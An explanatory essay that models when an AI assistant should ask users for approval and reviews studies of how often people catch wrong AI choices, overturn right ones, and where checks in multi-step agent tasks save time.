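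LookOut's question was easy to answer because the user knew whether she wanted an appointment. People often know much less about what they are approving. A traveller may approve a ticket without noticing that it is for Wednesday, and a programmer may approve a command without understanding what it deletes. Horvitz's method can include such mistakes in the value of asking, but then a designer can't see how much difference they make, so it helps to account for them separately.

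### The condition for asking

Suppose the assistant has picked a ticket and must either buy it or ask the traveller to approve it. Which is better depends on six quantities, whose values here are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the assistant's choice is wrong | 0.05 |
| q | Chance that she corrects a wrong choice | 0.8 |
| L | Loss she avoids by correcting it | £100 |
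| r | Chance that she overturns a right choice | 0.05 |
| M | Loss from overturning it | £20 |
| c | Cost of the interruption | £1 |

If the assistant buys without asking, her expected loss is pL, or £5. If it asks, she still loses p(1 − q)L, or £1, on wrong tickets that she fails to correct. She also loses (1 − p)rM, or 95p, by overturning right ones, and the interruption costs her £1. That makes £2.95, so asking saves her £2.05. Subtracting one total from the other in symbols gives the general condition, which is that asking pays when

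pqL − (1 − p)rM > c

The result is very sensitive to q, the share of wrong tickets the traveller catches. If she catches only 14%, asking prevents 70p of losses but costs £1.95, leaving her £1.25 worse off than if the assistant had just bought the ticket. With the other values unchanged, she has to catch at least 39% for asking to be worthwhile. A traveller who catches 14% could still benefit from being asked if a wrong ticket would cost her more than about £279.

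Better assistants should also ask for approval less often. When q is 0.8, asking is worthwhile if more than about 2.5% of the assistant's choices are wrong, but when q is 0.14, more than 13% have to be wrong. An approval request that made sense for last year's assistant may therefore waste time with this year's, unless the possible loss is very large.

The formula can account for the value someone places on having a say by subtracting it from c. This would answer a possible objection from defenders of asking first, that the formula counts only results. If a traveller likes choosing trains, her c might even be negative, and asking could then be worthwhile even if it led to slightly worse tickets.

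### How often people catch a wrong choice

A q of 0.14 is close to the refusal rate Anthropic found in its experiment with planted commands. The company hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in the session, but only about 5% did when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

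The testers' own files were not at risk, which probably made them less careful than someone working on her own project. They knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which may have made them more careful. The company also had a product to promote, as it did with its figures on approval rates. Even so, everyone who approved the planted command made a mistake.

The fall from 17% to 5% looks like the effect of fatigue or habit, though some of it may arise because people who click through requests quickly reach the fiftieth sooner. If the requests themselves cause the fall, each one takes time and also makes people less likely to catch later mistakes. Suppose fifty trivial questions lower the traveller's chance of catching a wrong £300 ticket from 17% to 5%, and 5% of tickets are wrong. The trivial questions then cost her an average of 0.05 × 0.12 × £300, or £1.80, on the expensive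 ticket alone, which a designer who judges each question separately will miss.

Training doesn't solve the problem, since Olson and Sarter's airline pilots often consented to faulty proposals from the automation. Their earlier paper, *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (1999), distinguishes conflicts in the goal from conflicts in how the automation carries it out. For example, an instruction to descend to an altitude above the aircraft's current one has an impossible goal. In an implementation conflict, the goal is fine but the automation does more or less than the pilot expects, or does it in an undesirable way.

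The pilots were especially poor at detecting the implementation conflicts, which makes sense because an approval request usually describes the goal. If the assistant asks the traveller whether to move her to the 8:05, she can judge whether she wants that train but may not think to ask whether the change also cancels her return seat. A request that mentioned the return seat would be more likely to get a useful answer.

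People can still miss information that is displayed to them. Olson's review of cockpit research describes pilots who check the instruments they expect to change and so overlook effects they didn't expect. In one simulator study, nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the page with the information they needed still missed the error, because the page was crowded with similar-looking numbers. Time pressure makes this worse, because people in a hurry use less of the available information and tend to stick with one strategy.

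### How often people overturn a right choice

People probably seldom refuse good choices when they can only say yes or no. Since users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, they can't be refusing much more than 3% of the good ones. People can do more damage when they can change a system's answer.

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) ran an online experiment in which 292 people chose whether to take a prediction from an algorithm or from another participant who was just as accurate. Some had to accept the prediction as it was, and others could adjust it. People chose the algorithm 66% of the time. The option to adjust raised that share by 7 percentage points but made the final decisions less accurate. People were less likely to adjust the algorithm's least accurate predictions than its other predictions.

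An adjustment can make a prediction slightly better or slightly worse, so the experiment doesn't give a single figure for r. It does show that the harm from changing good answers can exceed the benefit from changing bad ones.

The higher uptake could sometimes make up for this. The condition for asking assumes that the assistant will go ahead if it doesn't ask, but some people won't use an assistant that never asks. If the traveller would otherwise pick trains from an out-of-date timetable, an assistant that occasionally lets her replace a good choice with a worse one may still be an improvement. Sele and Chugunova's experiment couldn't show this benefit, because people who avoided the algorithm got equally accurate predictions. In a blog post with the same title as their paper, they write that the balance probably depends on how reliable the system is, how expert the person is, and whether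 she can see and understand the facts behind the recommendation.

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) makes it possible to compare an AI system alone directly with the same system when a person has the last word. Participants predicted which of 15 university students would drop out, using data such as grades and debts. After each prediction, they saw an AI system's suggestion and could change their answer. The analysis covers 283 people, most of whom also saw an explanation of the suggestion.

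| Who decides | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| The person alone | 65.5% |
| The person, after seeing the AI's suggestion | 72.3% |
| The AI alone | about 73% |

The suggestions clearly helped people. But anyone who already had the AI system would have gained nothing by consulting these participants, because the harm from rejecting right suggestions cancelled out the benefit of rejecting wrong ones. If both kinds of mistake were equally serious, consulting the participants took time without bringing any benefit.

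When the AI disagreed with participants' first answers, they switched to its suggestion 48% of the time if it was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong. They could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but not well enough to beat a system that was right more often than they were. They had no special knowledge of student support and worked from the same kind of data as the system. People who know something the AI doesn't, as a traveller does about her own plans, would probably do better.

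### Judging before seeing the advice

One way to raise q is to make people reach their own view before they see the system's. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) found in two experiments that incorrect advice from a supposed AI system affected people's judgements of defendants. Someone who sees the system's answer first is therefore not a fully independent check on it.

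Spillner and colleagues summarise earlier research on whether the person or the AI should judge first. In a 2022 study of clinical imaging by Fogliato and colleagues, people who recorded their own judgement before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI. In 2021 Buçinca and colleagues tested three designs meant to make people think, including one that had them decide first. All three reduced overreliance more than simply showing an explanation did, but participants liked them less. A designer who goes by user satisfaction may well remove a feature that prevents mistakes.

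People who agree less often with an AI aren't necessarily right more often. A person who has committed herself to an answer may be better at resisting a wrong suggestion but worse at accepting a right one, which would raise both q and r. Spillner and colleagues' data are consistent with this. The odds of switching to the AI's answer fell by 18% each time the length of a participant's thinking before the first answer doubled. The researchers suggest that people became attached to choices they had thought about in detail.

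The researchers found this pattern after their original study had gone wrong, so it needs confirming in a study designed to test it. They also didn't control how long people thought. People who took longer may have had better reasons for their answers, which would make it sensible to stick to them. But first answers that took more than 20 seconds were no more accurate (64.6%) than those that took less than two (65.4%).

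Judging first also makes the interruption much more work, because the person has to do the whole job instead of checking someone else's. That can be worthwhile for a doctor reading a scan, because the doctor is trained to do it and a missed tumour could kill the patient. It would not be worthwhile for a £41 train ticket, because a traveller who has already compared the trains herself has little use for an assistant.

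### Time that buys nothing

The studies by Agudo, Fogliato and Buçinca concern mistakes, but a delay can be useless even when it causes none. A delay is useful when people spend the time correcting decisions they would otherwise have got wrong. It is wasted if they decide no better, or if they correct some choices but spoil as many others.

Explanations in Spillner and colleagues' study wasted much of people's time by this standard. Compared with no explanation, a written one quadrupled the time people spent on their final answer, and a bar chart roughly tripled it. Among people with no experience of AI, those who read a written explanation switched to the AI's answer 76.7% of the time when it was right and 73.3% of the time when it was wrong. The text persuaded them without helping them tell good suggestions from bad ones. People with AI experience did somewhat better, switching 51.1% of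 the time when the AI was right and 36.9% when it was wrong.

Final answers that took longer were, if anything, less accurate. People were right 75.1% of the time when they decided within two seconds of seeing the suggestion and 66.8% of the time when they took more than 20. People presumably spent longest on the students who were hardest to judge, so this doesn't mean that thinking did harm. But a designer can't assume that slower answers are better, or treat time spent looking at a request as evidence of careful review.

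Most participants also didn't read the explanations closely. The researchers hid an instruction in one of them that told people to pick the wrong answer, and 87% of those who saw that version didn't follow it. The AI agreed with everyone's first answer in that case, so they had little reason to read on. Across all cases, people spent about half as long on their final answer when the AI agreed with them as when it didn't. That seems sensible, and an assistant could likewise keep its explanation short when it recommends the train its user usually takes and give more detail when it recommends a different one.

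Cutting the number of requests doesn't necessarily save time either, as Yan's experiment with standing rules showed.

### Checks in the middle of a long task

Asking can also save time when it avoids redoing work. Suppose the traveller asks an assistant to book a train, a hotel and a taxi, and it picks the wrong date for the train. If it checks with her after booking the train, it has to redo only that booking, rather than all three if it waits until the end.

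Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) model this idea in *When Should Users Check?*. They first watched eight people supervise commercial agents. The participants commonly checked the final result and, if it was wrong, went back through the steps to find the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the later steps. The table applies this sequence to a 12-step task.

| | One check at the end | Checks after steps 4, 8 and 12 |
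|---|---|---|
| Mistake in step 2 | Inspect 2 steps, redo 11 | Inspect 2 steps, redo 3 |
| Mistake in step 11 | Inspect 11 steps, redo 2 | Inspect 3 steps, redo 2 |

The extra checks avoid eight steps of repeated work if the mistake is in step 2, but only shorten the search if it is in step 11. Zhou and colleagues' model calculates the expected time for every possible arrangement of checks and selects the quickest. The calculation uses how likely each step is to succeed, how long a check takes, and how long it takes to find and redo a faulty step. In one example, five steps succeed 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85% of the time, and each check, inspection or redone step takes one unit of time. Once the user has confirmed the first step, the quickest arrangement is for her to check the second and third, then let the agent run to the end.

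Horvitz's method weighs a single decision, so it can't account for a mistake that ruins later steps. In the condition for asking, L would stand for the work that has to be redone, which is greatest when the mistake comes near the start of a task.

Zhou and colleagues tested the model with 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent that filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did every kind of task once with the model's checks and once with a single check at the end. The model's checks cut the average time by 13.54%, from 264.70 seconds to 228.86, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. How much time the checks saved depended on where the mistake was.

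| Position of the mistake | Effect of the extra checks on total time |
|---|---|
| Early | About 29% less |
| Middle | About 2% less |
| Late | 4.5% more |

Each check also took 38% less time on average than in the version with one check at the end, because people had only the latest steps to think about. About seven in ten participants agreed that the checks saved time, and the measured times support this. But such impressions can be wrong. Salerno and colleagues cite a study by Becker and colleagues in which early-2025 AI tools slowed down experienced developers who thought they were more productive.

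In practice, people would probably save less than 13.54%, because all the runs in the comparison contained a mistake. At the success rates that Zhou and colleagues assumed, about a third of runs would have had none, and the extra checks would only have slowed those down. On the other hand, the researchers spread the mistakes across early, middle and late steps, while an agent's first mistake is more likely to come early in a task, when checks help most. That would increase the savings.

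A larger difficulty is that the agent's working time made up 78% of the measured time. Participants sat and waited while it worked, so they waited less when it repeated less work. Someone who answers emails while her agent books a trip doesn't lose that time, but each extra check interrupts her. She could easily find the version with the shorter total time more annoying.

The model also assumes that people notice a mistake when they check for one. In the small study with eight observed participants, people missed a mistake in five of 40 runs. Judging by the testers in Anthropic's experiment, the proportion could be much higher among people who have already approved fifty steps. A missed mistake is especially harmful under this model because every step before an approved check is assumed to be correct and is not checked again.

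People are not necessarily good at deciding where to put checks. Participants wanted fewer checks for tasks they thought trivial, such as filling a shopping cart, and were then frustrated when the agent got those tasks wrong. The shopping agent had the lowest success rate per step of the three agents (87.5%), and checks saved the largest share of time on its tasks (17.44%). A system with accurate records of its own failures may predict better than its user when it needs checking.

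Time is also the only loss counted in Zhou and colleagues' model. They suggest adding money and other risks, and requiring a check before high-stakes actions however accurate the agent is. Repeating work will not bring back a permanently deleted file, so a check placed to save time may come too late.

### Asking what the person wants

An approval request prevents a mistake only if the traveller notices that something is wrong, which has probability q. An open question about what she wants gives the assistant information that lowers p, the probability of a wrong choice, even if she wouldn't have noticed the mistake.

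Suppose that asking her about changes and early mornings costs £2 of her time and lowers the chance of a wrong ticket from 5% to 3%. With £100 at stake, the answers save her £2 on one journey, so she breaks even. If the assistant remembers them for 20 journeys, they save her £40. A traveller who catches only 14% of wrong tickets would lose £25 over the same 20 journeys by answering an approval request for each one. (These figures are also invented, and a traveller whose tastes changed after five journeys would save less.)

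Consultation makes the most difference when checking the result would not reveal a mistake. In some of the hotel bookings that Zhou and colleagues observed, the agent chose a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport links. Participants found it hard to say whether that was wrong, because it depended on how much they cared about price, which nobody had settled beforehand. One participant, whose result was far from what they had wanted, said that they could have clarified their intentions if the agent had stopped earlier.

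In a post on how it designs agents, Anthropic distinguishes between information an agent can find through research and questions of preference or intent that only the user can answer. If a company refuses to reimburse a hotel bill because it is over the nightly limit, the agent can look up the limit, but only the employee can decide whether to argue with the finance department or pay the difference herself. Asking her about the limit would waste her time, but if the agent paid the difference without asking, it would be making her decision for her.

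Anthropic says it trains its models to pause in ambiguous situations, and that Claude stops to check with the user about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones. People interrupt it only slightly more often on complex tasks. This suggests that the agent raises some issues users would not have raised, but the number of questions doesn't show whether they were the right ones. The company acknowledges that an agent gives up most of the autonomy that makes it useful if it stops at every possible question.

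Open questions take longer to answer than yes-or-no questions, and people can be wrong about what they want. A traveller may say that she doesn't mind changing trains, then regret it while waiting at Crewe. She may also have no view about leaving early until she sees that the 7:20 train is £23 cheaper. Reviewing a plan partly avoids this problem because she can react to something definite before the assistant spends any money. That may be one reason users of Claude Code reject so many more plans than single actions.

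None of these studies gave some people open questions and others approval requests for the same task, so the case for asking people what they want rests more on reasoning than on measurement. That reasoning is strongest at the start of a task. Zhou and colleagues think that early mistakes often come from poorly communicated goals, and those mistakes cause the most repeated work. If the assistant asks the traveller about price before it looks at hotels, it could save her an hour of rebooking, but if it asks after paying a non-refundable deposit, it is too late to prevent the mistake.
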